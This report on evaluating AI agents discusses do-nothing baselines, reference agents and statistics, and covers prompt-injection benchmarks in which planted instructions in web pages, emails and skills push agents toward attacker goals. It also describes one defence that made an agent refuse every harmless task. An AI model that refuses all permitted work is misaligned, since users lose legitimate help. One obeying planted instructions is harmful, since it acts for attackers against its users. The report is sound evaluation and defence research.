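HAL's maintainers confirmed the problem in October 2026. They now describe the Generalist's airline scores as a lower bound and not directly comparable with Tool-Calling's, but they have not changed the scores.

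### Possible fixes

The most direct fix is to require an output in every task in which the agent should change nothing. In the refund task, the agent might have to tell the customer which fare rule prevents the refund, so a silent agent would fail. This output has to be hard to guess, and the grader has to reject an agent that lists every possible answer, or an agent that outputs all the data will still pass.

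The grader could also check that the agent consulted the policy before it refused. This is easy in the Generalist, which has to open a file to read the policy. Tool-Calling puts the policy in the model's instructions, so there is no separate action to look for. Checking whether the agent looked up the customer's ticket would work in both designs. But an agent could look up the ticket and then ignore it, so the check proves only that the agent had the information it needed.

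Such a check also needs a reliable record of what the agent did, and HAL's records were unreliable. Tau-bench keeps one list of every action in an episode, including those the grader takes when it carries out the reference solution. HAL saved the whole list as the agent's actions. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had made no tool calls, but the record contained the complete reference solution. A program that searched these records for a ticket lookup could therefore have credited an agent that did nothing. Liu recommends labelling each action with the program that produced it.

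Publishing the do-nothing score is easier than either of these fixes because it takes one run and no language model. It doesn't repair the benchmark, but readers who saw 35% next to the do-nothing agent's 38% would know to look further. Splitting the results by task type would help more, since the do-nothing agent would then get 100% on the 19 no-change tasks and 0% on the other 31. Liu also proposes publishing the share of episodes that reached the grader. Readers who saw "0.30, with 51% graded" would have had reason to doubt the Generalist's score.

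Tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench, has clearly adopted only the first fix, and perhaps only in part. According to *Divergent Paths* (2026), an agent passes if the final database and any required communications match the reference. Tau-bench already required outputs for some tasks, so the fix is complete only if every no-change task now requires one. A do-nothing agent will still pass any no-change task that has neither a required output nor another check. The rule doesn't require the agent to consult the policy or look anything up.

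The old 38% figure doesn't carry over to tau2-bench either. Liu reports that the benchmark's 1.0.0 release substantially changed the grading criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. When Liu applied the new criteria to 800 saved episodes, 77 changed from pass to fail or the reverse. The do-nothing score may also have changed, so the benchmark's maintainers would need to measure it again for each release.

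## When does a low harm rate come from inability or blanket refusal?

Many safety tests of language-model agents count harmful outcomes instead of completed tasks. An agent can score well on them by doing nothing, by refusing every request, or by failing to complete the harmful actions it starts. The reason for a good score matters to anyone who plans to upgrade the model, because a more capable one may complete the harmful actions that the old one could not.

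Most of the tests below use prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. The user's request is harmless. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal, and benign task success is the share of ordinary, harmless tasks that it completes.

### Starting an attack and finishing it

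*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tested web agents on working copies of a code-hosting site and a discussion forum. The user asked for something easy, such as a comment on a post, and the agent came across planted instructions while doing it. For each of 84 cases, a language model read the transcript and judged whether the agent had begun to follow those instructions. One program then checked whether the agent had achieved the attacker's goal, and another checked whether it had completed the user's task. Evtimov and colleagues included the last check because an agent that stops immediately is trivially secure.

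These are three of the thirteen configurations in the April 2025 version:

| Agent | Began the attack | Completed the attack | Completed the user's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 85.7% | 16.7% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini with tool calling | 53.6% | 0% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o with a warning | 16.7% | 0% | 86.9% |

OpenAI's o1 began and completed attacks at the highest rates, but it finished only 14 of the 72 it began. When Evtimov and colleagues labelled a GPT-4o agent's actions by hand, they found that it often got confused and clicked on irrelevant things, even when its written reasoning was about the attacker's goal. The later abstract of *WASP* calls this "security by incompetence".

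The other two agents both have an attack success rate of zero. GPT-4o-mini began 45 attacks and finished none, but it completed only 25 of the 84 user tasks, so its zero is weak evidence of caution. GPT-4o, whose instructions warned it against obeying text on web pages, began 14 attacks and completed 73 user tasks. Its zero is much better evidence of resistance, though it also failed to finish the attacks it began.

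Success on benign tasks can overstate an agent's ability. Evtimov and colleagues deliberately chose easy user tasks, but most of the attacker's goals take several steps. On a set of harder tasks with no planted attack, the GPT-4o agent without the warning completed only 19%. A fairer control would have the user request the same action the attacker wants in a setting where it is legitimate, such as adding a real colleague to a project. If the agent fails at that too, its failure under attack isn't evidence of resistance.

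### Do more capable agents do more harm?

Evtimov and colleagues warned that more capable agents might be more vulnerable unless developers also improved the agents' defences. Their scores are now out of date, but newer tests are relevant to the prediction.

*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tests coding agents whose actions have physical effects. With GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, the overall attack success rate was 72.22% at low reasoning effort, 75.00% at medium and 94.29% at high. No model refused a task or asked for confirmation, so refusals can't explain the lower rates.

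This fits the prediction in general, but it is weaker evidence about planted instructions because the totals also include harmful user requests and robustness tests. For planted instructions alone, the rate stayed between 81.82% and 90.91% in all five model settings. Those rates would match 9 and 10 successes in 11 cases, so most of Astra's increase must have come from the other tests.

*The Agent in the Middle* (2026) tests whether attacks on web services still work when an AI agent (Claude Code, Codex or Grok Build) relays the requests. It attributes each attack that failed at the agent to a refusal, a change to the input that removed the attack, or a malformed or abandoned call. The agents carried through 38 to 40 of 44 attacks and completed 76% to 83% of harmless tasks. The differences between agents came from execution errors, and similar errors made some harmless tasks fail. Because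 at most two attacks failed at each agent, the paper rightly does not rank the agents on security.

Greater ability doesn't have to bring more harm. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SkillSafetyBench*, plotted attack success against task success for nine combinations of model and agent software. They planted misleading material in skills, which are packages of instructions and files that extend an agent, and in the files around them. Four of the nine results, each from 155 cases, were:

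| Software and model | Attack success | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 15.5% | 40.0% |
| Claude Code with GLM-5.1 | 33.5% | 37.4% |
| Codex with MiniMax-M2.7 | 33.5% | 17.4% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 41.8% | 42.6% |

Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 completed about equally many tasks, but attacks succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.5. The agent software contributes to this gap. Attacks on GLM-5.1 succeeded 50.3% of the time in Codex and 33.5% of the time in Claude Code, with almost the same task success.

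GLM-5.1 in Claude Code and MiniMax-M2.7 in Codex had the same attack success rate, but the MiniMax agent completed fewer than half as many tasks. If the MiniMax agent became better at its work without becoming harder to mislead, its attack success rate could rise.

A low task success rate under attack could reflect hard tasks or the attack's interference. Jin and colleagues therefore ran GPT-5.4 in Codex on a matched set of 60 cases with and without the attack. It completed 50.0% of the clean tasks and 31.7% of the attacked ones, so half of the tasks were too hard for this agent anyway, and the attack accounts for the further drop. In some runs, the agent completed both the user's task and the attack, so the harm wasn't just a by-product of failing.

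### Agents that never meet the hazard

A weak agent may never open the message that contains the planted instructions. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MobileWorldSafety*, account for this in a test of six agents on 142 tasks in real Android apps. They label each run as one of the following:

- Executed or partial: the agent carried out all or part of the attack.
- Defended: it resisted the attack and completed the user's task.
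- Stalled: it resisted the attack but failed the user's task.
- Run failed: it never reached the planted instructions.

Their attack success rate leaves out only the last group:

attack success rate = (executed + partial) / (all runs − run failed)

The final column below shows what the rate would be if those runs counted as safe:

| Agent | Run failed | Executed or partial | Stalled | Defended | Attack success | Share of all 142 |
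|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12 | 87 | 4 | 39 | 66.9% | 61.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 | 57 | 10 | 53 | 47.5% | 40.1% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 53 | 36 | 11 | 42 | 40.4% | 25.4% |

MAI-UI-8B, a small model that specialises in operating apps, benefits most from the uncorrected rate, because it missed the planted instructions in 53 tasks. The correction is more careful than SafeHarness's, which dropped every failed run. It keeps runs in the denominator when the agent read the planted instructions and then failed its task, and it counts any harm whether or not the agent completed the task.

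Like other rates per encounter, the corrected rates cover a different set of tasks for each agent, 89 for MAI-UI-8B and 130 for Gemini 3 Pro. Comparing the agents only on tasks where both reached the planted instructions would remove this difference.

Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, report a more extreme case of a low harm rate that came from inability. Their agents searched a network of academic papers that included planted fake papers citing each other in a loop. GPT-4o entered this trap in 94.6% of runs and Llama-3-70B in only 5.6%. But Llama retrieved a paper and followed a reference in just 8 of its runs (1.8%), and it entered the trap in 7 of those 8. Zhan and colleagues call this "incapacity, not immunity" and treat such an agent as untested.

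If the two percentages cover the same runs, the agent entered the trap in more runs than met the definition of engagement, so the definition left out some runs in which the agent could be trapped. The corrected rate will also be wrong unless the definition of a hazard encounter includes every run in which the violation is possible.

### Two defences with the same zero

A defence can also prevent every attack by making the agent refuse everything. In *The Same Zero*, Yin (2026) built a small test agent that could transfer money, send emails, delete files and post comments. The test has 30 malicious scenarios, each with 12 versions of the attack, and 20 harmless scenarios.

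One defence combines a gate with a check on the details of each action. The gate blocks high-risk actions unless the platform has recorded the user's confirmation, and the check restricts things like who can receive a transfer. The other defence combines a warning in the model's instructions with a keyword filter. With DeepSeek's chat model as the agent, the results were:

| Defence | Attack success | Harmless tasks completed | 95% interval |
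|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 20 of 20 | 84–100% |
| Gate and check | 0% | 20 of 20 | 84–100% |
| Warning and keyword filter | 0% | 0 of 20 | 0–16% |

The keyword filter alone let through all the harmless tasks and 20% of the attacks. The warning alone stopped every attack and harmless task, so it caused the blanket refusal.

The intervals use Wilson's method, which still gives a sensible range when all or none of the attempts succeed. For 20 successes in 20 attempts, the lower limit is

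20 / (20 + 1.96²) = 0.84

The intervals for the two defences are far apart, so chance is not a plausible explanation. However, an interval covers only chance variation among tasks like the 20 in the test. Yin also ran both defences on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a public benchmark for agents that encounter planted instructions, with 576 attacked runs per defence:

| Defence | Attack success | User tasks completed |
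|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 86.6% |
| Warning and keyword filter | 1.9% | 87.7% |
| Gate and check | 0.5% | 79.7% |
| AgentDojo's tool filter | 0.0% | 25.0% |

Here the warning and keyword filter did not appear to reduce task completion, and the completion rate was far above the earlier interval of 0% to 16%. The total refusal was therefore specific to the first test. The tool filter, a defence that comes with AgentDojo, has a milder form of the same problem. It prevented every attack, but the agent using it completed less than a third as many tasks as the undefended agent, against which only 25 of the 576 attacks succeeded.

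Yin, the paper's only author, has an interest in the result because he devised the classification of defences that guided the choice of the gate and check. He also built the first test and both of its defences. On three other sets of AgentDojo tasks, the gate and check were not clearly better than no defence. The results are good evidence that two defences with zero attack success can differ completely in usefulness, but weak evidence that gates are better in general.

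### What to count on harmless tasks

Harmless tasks reveal blanket refusal only if the evaluator counts how many the agent completes. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) gave five models 60 risky requests and 60 safe ones. The models couldn't see the facts that decided whether an action was allowed. In one case, a user asks the agent to share a folder with a new engineer, but the folder contains a document meant only for managers and human resources.

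| Model | Violations in 60 risky cases | Violations in 60 safe cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54 | 8 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 | 3 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58 | 2 | 60 |
| GPT-5 mini | 59 | 2 | 61 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 59 | 3 | 62 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the fewest violations in risky cases and made the most errors in safe ones. Those errors were also violations, not refusals, so they don't show that the model was overcautious, although an overcautious model can produce the same pattern. The models differ by only three violations in total, and Wu and Gong warn against ranking them on a test of this size.

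A model that refused all 120 requests would have no violations in either column and rank first. The same problem limits what we can learn from a second experiment, in which Wu and Gong added general rules to the models' instructions. Violations fell from 286 to 122 out of 300 in risky cases, but only from 18 to 17 in safe cases. The models may have applied the rules selectively or declined more requests of both kinds. Counting completed safe requests would show which. Wu and Gong do count overblocking for Sentinel, their filter, which has access to the hidden facts. It blocked 5 of 295 harmless runs and missed 37 of 304 violations.

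*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) combines completion and safety in one measure. Completion under policy is the share of tasks that the agent completes without breaking any of the rules attached to them. Three older agents built on GPT-4o completed 24.3% of tasks on average, but only 15.0% under policy.

The share of completed tasks that involved no violation, calculated as completion under policy divided by completion, can make a weak agent look careful. WebVoyager completed 12.8% of tasks and 10.3% under policy, a ratio of 80%. WorkArena-Legacy completed 26% and 15%, a ratio of 58%. Levy and colleagues explain that WebVoyager seldom reached the points where the rules applied, so its higher ratio doesn't show that it was more careful. It ranks last of the three agents on completion under policy.

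### Counting harm stage by stage

An evaluator can find out where an attack failed by counting how many cases reach each stage between the hazard and the harm. This extends the earlier split between exposure and violations per encounter:

P(harm) = P(hazard met)
× P(harmful step proposed | hazard met)
× P(step executable | proposed)
× P(step executed | executable)
× P(harm done | executed)

The vertical bar means "given", so each probability covers only the cases that passed the previous stage. A zero at any stage makes the whole product zero, but its meaning depends on the stage:

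| First stage with a zero | Likely meaning | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard met | The agent is untested | Why it never got there |
| Harmful step proposed | The model resisted the attack, or refused everything | Benign task success |
| Step executable | The model tried, but its step was incomplete or malformed | Whether a more capable model would succeed |
| Step executed | Something outside the model blocked the step | Which actions the block covers, and whether it also stops harmless ones |
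| Harm done | The step had no harmful effect, or the test missed it | The log of actions as well as the final state |

In Yin's tests, no harmful action ran under either defence, but the attacks failed at different stages. With the gate and check, the model proposed a harmful action with all the details needed to run it in 49.7% of attacks, and the defence blocked every one. With the warning and keyword filter, the model proposed a harmful action in 23.3% of attacks but never supplied usable details. The second result depends on how the model responds to the warning, so another model or a stronger attack could change it.

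The gate's zero is more dependable, but only for actions the gate covers. All three attacks that got past it in AgentDojo's banking tasks were password changes, which have no recipient for the gate to check. The last stage needs scrutiny too, because AgentDojo's official checks missed 11 harmful actions that appeared in the logs.

It also helps to record why the agent didn't carry out an attack. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) does this for 171 failed attacks on Browser Use, a web agent. The agent explicitly refused in 108 of them (63%). In the other 63 attacks, it ran out of time, chose invalid actions or got stuck on a page. More than a third of the attacks therefore failed because the agent was unable to complete them. The 108 refusals are evidence of good judgement only if the agent also accepts harmless requests.

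Zero rates at later stages of an attack are based on fewer cases. In the WASP results, GPT-4o-mini finished none of the 45 attacks it began, and GPT-4o with the warning finished none of 14. The 95% Wilson upper limits on their chances of finishing an attack they have begun are about 8% and 22%. The true uncertainty is probably larger because many of WASP's cases are variations on the same few tasks.

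## Which reference agents should run on the same scenarios?

A hit rate of 4% may be good or bad, depending on how other agents do in the same scenarios. Five reference agents are especially useful for finding out:

| Reference agent | What it reveals | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Do-nothing | The score that inaction earns | It scores about as well as the tested agent |
| Random | The score that aimless activity earns | It often reaches the goal, or never breaks a rule |
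| Reward-only, trained without safety terms | Whether the hazards affect an agent that ignores them | It has few violations |
| Expert, such as a skilled human | Whether an agent can do the task safely | It fails or breaks rules |
| Simple rule, such as constant speed | How much of the test requires no skill | It scores close to the tested agent |

In the room example, the reckless agent's 30 hits show that the obstacle is in the way, and the careful agent's 90 goals show that most attempts can succeed.

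The reward-only agent is easy to overlook. In Safety Gym, this agent is PPO. If a reward-only agent almost never causes harm, a safety method has little to prevent. This was the case in Yin's banking tests, where attacks seldom succeeded even against the undefended agent.

A random agent needs a precise definition, because two random agents may score differently. *Design and implementation of an environment* (2021) uses two random agents on a simulated power grid. One keeps exactly one line disconnected at any time and picks a new line at each step. The other rearranges a random substation at each step and never deliberately restores it, so its changes can accumulate.

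If an expert or any other agent completes a scenario safely, a safe solution exists, but an expert's failure doesn't prove that there is none, because the expert may have missed it.

### A scale that starts at inaction

Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) is a series of competitions from RTE, the company that runs France's transmission grid. Agents operate a simulated grid in five-minute steps, mainly by switching lines on or off and rerouting electricity through substations. A line that stays overloaded for too long disconnects, which can overload other lines and cause a blackout. An agent that does nothing therefore risks a blackout, though it can often keep the grid running for a while.

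*Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2019) describes how the organisers used reference agents to design the first competition. A do-nothing agent did much better than random actions. Other agents each kept the grid in one fixed alternative layout, and a selected group of them together solved 85% of the overloads, which showed that most of the problems had a solution. A greedy agent, which simulated every single action and took the one with the best immediate result, tended to get stuck in bad layouts.

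The original score added up the spare capacity on the lines and gave zero for a scenario that ended in a blackout. An agent could thus collect points in a calm scenario without doing anything. Marot and colleagues later rescaled the scores:

normalised score = 100 × (agent − do-nothing) / (oracle − do-nothing)

The oracle is a program that knows the whole scenario in advance and searches thousands of layouts for the best sequence. In an invented example, the raw scores are 900 for the do-nothing agent, 950 for the tested agent and 1,000 for the oracle. The tested agent gets 50 because its raw score is halfway between the other two, even though it is only 5% below the oracle's. In one real scenario, the entries Smart Dispatcher and Lebron James got −10.5 and 90.2. Smart Dispatcher was very active, but it left the grid with less spare capacity than doing nothing would have.

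In *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021), the organisers describe the scale for the 2020 competition, which they applied to each of 24 week-long scenarios and then averaged:

| Result | Score |
|---|---|
| Immediate blackout | −100 |
| Same as the do-nothing agent | 0 |
| Scenario completed | 80 |
| Completed, with operating costs a further 20% lower | 100 |

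The winner scored 59.26 on one track and 51.06 on the other. The second-placed agent on the first track scored 46.89 with only 173 substation changes across all the scenarios, or about seven per scenario. Comparing it with a do-nothing agent shows that these few changes were useful, although the agent could have looked nearly inactive from its action count alone.

The 2022 competition also put the do-nothing agent at 0 on a scale from −100 to 100. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (Serré, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2022) explains that the score combines the costs of energy losses, the agent's actions and blackouts. The blackout cost is so high that an agent that completes a scenario always scores higher than one that doesn't, however expensive its actions.

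On that scale, *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) lists an average of 41.8 for TopoAgentFix, a corrected version of an agent from earlier work, and 37.9 for a greedy agent. The do-nothing agent lasted a median of 229 steps, or about 19 hours. TopoAgentFix improves greatly on inaction, but the greedy agent achieves most of the same improvement by looking one step ahead. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, uses the do-nothing agent as a basic check and describes a learned agent as quite good if it gets close to the greedy one.

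If inaction scores zero, a zero can mean either a completed scenario or an early blackout, so readers also need the survival time. In the forum thread *0 Score Issue*, djmax008 (2020) asked why an agent that had survived an entire scenario scored zero. The organisers replied that a do-nothing agent had survived it too.

Fixing the do-nothing agent's score at 0 also hides changes in difficulty. Two of the 2020 competitions differed only in whether an opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines. A simple baseline called reco_powerline scored 25.75 without the opponent and 10.76 with it, while the do-nothing agent scored 0 in both.

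The organisers also found the scale too harsh just below zero, where a difference of a few steps could lower an agent's score by up to 20 points. Suppose the do-nothing agent causes a blackout after 20 of the 2,016 steps, and the score depends only on survival time. Another agent then loses 5 points for each step it falls short of 20, but gains only 0.04 for each step it survives beyond 20.

### Removing scenes that a trivial agent solves

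*NAVSIM* (2024) uses a trivial agent to choose the scenarios. It is a driving benchmark made from recordings of real traffic. The agent sees the sensor data up to the start of a scene and commits to a path for the next four seconds. The simulator drives the car along that path while everyone else repeats their recorded movements. The score for a scene is

score = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

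- NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 1 otherwise.
- DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area and 1 otherwise.
- EP is the car's progress, from 0 to 1, relative to what a rule-based planner could safely achieve.
- TTC is 1 if the car always keeps enough time to avoid a collision, and 0 otherwise.
- C is 1 for a comfortable ride and 0 otherwise.

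Most recorded driving consists of waiting or going straight at a steady speed. Over the full set of recordings, an agent that simply kept its speed and direction scored 79%, compared with 91% for the human drivers. The developers therefore removed a scene if either condition held:

- The constant-speed agent scored above 80%, which made the scene too easy.
- The human scored below 80%, which suggested an error in the data or a scene without an acceptable solution.

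On the remaining scenes, the constant-speed agent scored 22% and the human 95%. Some of this change is automatic, because the filter removes exactly the scenes where the first did well and the second did badly. Better evidence comes from agents that played no part in the filtering. These are some of the results on the roughly 12,000 test scenes:

| Agent | Collision subscore (NC) | Progress (EP) | Score |
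|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | 68.0% | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Blind network | 93.0% | 62.8% | 65.6% |
| UniAD | 97.8% | 78.8% | 83.4% |
| TransFuser | 97.7% | 79.2% | 84.0% |
| Human | 100% | 87.5% | 94.8% |

The blind network receives the car's speed and acceleration and a command to go left, right or straight, but no sensor data about the road. UniAD and TransFuser do receive that data and score about 18 points higher on the filtered test, so perceiving the road does improve the score. The collision subscore alone would be much weaker evidence of this, since the blind network already gets 93% on it.

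A constant-speed agent doesn't replace a do-nothing agent. Suppose a car starts at rest and stays there when it should set off. NAVSIM doesn't count a collision against a stationary car, so NC is 1, and DAC is 1 if the car is on the road. If TTC and C are also 1, the score is 7/12, or 58%, with no progress at all. A car already moving would have to brake first, so its score would differ. The 58% is calculated from the formula and is not a published result, but it suggests an agent that always stops could score well above the constant-speed agent's 20.6%. The developers could check this with a single run.

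The filter also removes many scenes in which the car should wait, because a stationary car solves them by keeping its speed. This leaves fewer scenes that can catch an agent that sets off when it shouldn't. The L2RPN organisers kept some easy scenarios for this reason. One had no overloads, and in others the overloads disappeared without any action, so an agent that overreacted could do worse than one that waited. Publishing separate results for the removed scenes would let NAVSIM's users check for overreaction too.

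The human score is a useful reference but not a ceiling. *Driving on Registers* (2026) lists a learned model at 94.6%, almost level with the human, and a rule-based planner at 89.1%. A newer version of the benchmark also uses the human as a reference for individual rules. According to *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026), an agent gets full marks on a rule if the human driver broke it in the same scene. This is sensible if the human had to cross a line to pass a parked van, and it keeps the scene available for testing other rules. However, an agent that crosses the line for no good reason also gets full marks.

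### Comparing agents seed by seed

The most informative comparison is a paired run, in which two agents face the same scenario with the same random seed. The seed is the number from which the simulator generates its random events, such as where an obstacle appears. The evaluator calculates the difference between the agents for each seed and then averages the differences. The variance of a single difference is

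Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive if the seeds that are hard for one agent also tend to be hard for the other. Pairing then removes some of the noise, because an unlucky scenario lowers both scores. If the agents run on independent seeds, the covariance is zero. Statisticians call this kind of pairing "common random numbers", and *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) traces it to a 1953 paper.

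Suppose that agents A and B run on the same 100 seeds. A has 90 clean successes and B has 81:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 78 | 12 |
| A fails | 3 | 7 |

If we score each clean success as 1 and everything else as 0, the variances are 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.090 for A and 0.81 × 0.19 = 0.154 for B. The covariance is 0.78 − 0.90 × 0.81 = 0.051. The variance of the difference is therefore 0.142, compared with 0.244 for independent runs. A's lead of 9 percentage points has an approximate 95% interval of 2 to 16 points with pairing and −1 to 19 without it. Independent runs would need about 172 seeds per agent to match the precision of 100 paired seeds.

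An exact paired test, known as McNemar's exact test, uses only the 15 seeds on which the agents differ. If neither agent were better, each of these would be equally likely to favour A or B, like a coin toss. The probability that A wins at least 12 of them is

(455 + 105 + 15 + 1) / 2¹⁵ = 0.0176

The four numbers are how many ways there are to win exactly 12, 13, 14 and 15 of them. Doubling the result, to allow for an equally large lead by B, gives p = 0.035. A standard unpaired test compares 90% with 81% as if the agents had run on different seeds, and gives p = 0.07. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the difference is statistically significant only in the paired test, although both tests use the same success rates.

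*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) shows that the benefit of pairing depends on how strongly the agents' results correlate across seeds. If the seeds that suit one agent are bad for the other, the covariance is negative and pairing adds noise. If a do-nothing agent fails on every seed, its results have no variance, so pairing doesn't change the precision of the comparison. It's still worth running a do-nothing agent on the same seeds, because any scenario it passes can be solved without acting.

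The p-value of 0.035 also applies only to these two trained agents, because training the same design again can give a different agent. Three training runs of TransFuser scored 83.3%, 84.0% and 84.4% on NAVSIM, a wider spread than the gap between TransFuser and UniAD in the table above. An evaluator would have to repeat the training as well as the test to conclude that one training method is better than another.

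### When the same seed gives different events

Using the same seed doesn't guarantee that both agents face the same events. Many simulators take all their random numbers from a single sequence, in the order in which they need them. Suppose that braking requires a random number, to make the brakes slightly unreliable, and that only agent A brakes:

| Random number | Use in A's run | Use in B's run |
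|---|---|---|
| First | Weather | Weather |
| Second | Braking strength | Does pedestrian 1 cross? |
| Third | Does pedestrian 1 cross? | Does pedestrian 2 cross? |

From the second number on, the two runs use the sequence differently. Pedestrian 1 may step into the road in one run and stay on the pavement in the other, for reasons unrelated to either agent's driving. This problem is especially likely with a do-nothing agent, because its actions usually diverge from the other agent's at the first step.

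Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026) describe the same fault in epidemic simulations in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*. In their example, a vaccine prevents one person's infection, so the program no longer needs a random number for that person's incubation time. The next person's infection then depends on a different number, even though the vaccine had no effect on them. Buffalo and colleagues stress that each run is still a valid simulation and that averages over many seeds are still correct. But the evaluator loses the benefit of pairing and can't safely attribute a difference on one seed to the agents.

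A common remedy is to give each source of randomness its own stream of random numbers, such as one for weather, one for pedestrians, one for brakes and one for the agent's own choices. In the table, drawing an extra number for the brakes would then not affect the pedestrians. Grid2Op, the software behind L2RPN, has separate seeds for the environment and the agent. RTE (2023) also recommends, in its scoring code, always using the same seeds with a given environment, because the software doesn't reliably recalculate the stored reference results when the settings change. Otherwise, an evaluator could compare an agent with a do-nothing agent that ran under different conditions.

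Separate streams don't solve the whole problem. If one agent's route brings an additional pedestrian into the simulation, that pedestrian may use up a number and shift all the later ones in the pedestrian stream. Buffalo and colleagues therefore recommend calculating each random number from the seed and a label for the event:

random number = g(seed, event label)

Here g is a fixed function that turns its inputs into a random-looking number. The label "pedestrian 7, crossing decision, step 120" gives the same number in both runs, whatever happened earlier. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) similarly aligns the numbers for each decision by each simulated person at each time step.

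Someone still has to decide which events count as the same. If a pedestrian reaches the kerb at step 120 in one run and step 130 in the other, these count as two unrelated decisions if the label includes the step, but as the same decision if the label is "first crossing decision". Either can be reasonable, but the choice determines what the comparison holds constant.

Buffalo and colleagues' placebo example suggests a simple test, which is to run the same agent twice on the same seed and have the simulator draw an extra, unused random number in one of the runs. If the results differ, the random numbers are not properly aligned. Identical results are encouraging but don't prove that the numbers will stay aligned after every change.

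NAVSIM avoids the problem because the other road users repeat a recording, so a deterministic agent gets the same score every time. But they can't react to the agent, so a car behind that would have braked in reality may hit an agent that slows down. NAVSIM doesn't count these rear-end collisions against the agent, which is fair in a replay but makes unnecessary braking look less harmful than it might be.

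### What zero violations show

Reference agents can't tell us how much confidence to put in a zero, because that depends on the number of trials. Suppose an agent has a probability p of a hit in each episode, independently of the others. The probability of no hits in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

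For n = 100, the bound is 2.95%. If the true rate were higher, 100 episodes would pass without a hit less than 5% of the time. For large n, the bound is close to 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who described it in 1983.

The motionless agent in the room also has no hits in 100 episodes, so its bound per episode is 3% as well. For a bound per encounter, n has to be the number of hazard encounters:

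| Encounters without a violation | 95% upper bound per encounter |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% (no information) |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If an agent met the hazard in only 5 of its 100 episodes, once in each, its hit rate per encounter could be as high as 45%. The rule of three would give 60%, because it is a poor approximation for small samples. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, recommends it only for samples of more than 30. The exact formula works for any n, and replacing 0.05 with 0.01 gives a 99% bound. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* cites this choice of confidence level as an advantage of its own formula over the rule of three.

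The formula also shows how long a test has to be. The bound falls below 1% per encounter after 299 encounters without a violation. If an agent meets a hazard in only 5% of its episodes, that takes about 6,000 episodes. Putting a hazard in every scenario would reduce the number of episodes to 299.

These bounds assume independent trials that are typical of the situations the evaluator cares about. Repeating one scenario a hundred times with a deterministic agent and simulator gives the same result each time, so it counts as one trial. Five encounters with the same easy obstacle provide little evidence about how the agent handles harder ones.

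A violation count of zero can also mean that the simulator failed to record the violations. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a medical study with no recorded harms to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. In a simulation, running the reward-only agent on the same seeds is a quick way to test the counter. If the agent drives into obstacles and the count stays at zero, the counter is not working.

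## What do individual runs show that averages do not?

In a run without a violation, the agent may have worked carefully, moved aimlessly or done nothing. To see which, an evaluator can count simple features of every run, read or replay a sample, and then change the scenario to find out what caused the behavior. Counting comes first because the simulator has usually recorded the data already, and the counts show which runs are worth reading.

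### What to count

| Count | In a passive agent | Innocent behaviour that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| How episodes end (goal, violation, timeout, crash or refusal) | Mostly timeouts or refusals | Slow work, or a scenario with no route to the goal |
| Share of null actions | Often close to 100% | Waiting for a red light or a slow tool |
| Distance moved, or tools called | Often close to zero | A goal near the start, or a question that needs no tools |
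| Time to goal | Undefined | A scenario that no agent can finish |
| Hazard encounters | Few or none | A skilful route around the hazards |
| Closest approach to a hazard | About the distance at the start | A goal in the opposite direction |
| Variety of states visited | A few states, repeated | A corridor that allows only one route |

Crashes need their own category, because a run in which the software failed also has no violations and says nothing about the agent.

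No single count is enough. The next table adds a fourth agent to the room example, which walks back and forth near the start. The time limit is 60 seconds, the obstacle is 5 metres from the start, and an encounter means coming within a metre of the obstacle. All figures are newly invented except the original three agents' endings and encounters.

| | Motionless | Pacing | Careful | Reckless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
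| Goals / hits / timeouts | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 90 / 4 / 6 | 70 / 30 / 0 |
| Null actions | 100% | 0% | 13% | 0% |
| Average distance moved | 0 m | 60 m | 11 m | 9 m |
| Average time to goal | undefined | undefined | 30 s | 12 s |
| Episodes with an encounter | 0 | 0 | 94 | 100 |
| Median closest approach | 5 m | 4 m | 0.6 m | 0.1 m |
| Share of the floor visited | 1% | 4% | 35% | 20% |

The pacing agent takes no null actions and travels the greatest distance, so a check for motionlessness would miss it. Its closest approach and the small area it covers show that it is only pacing.

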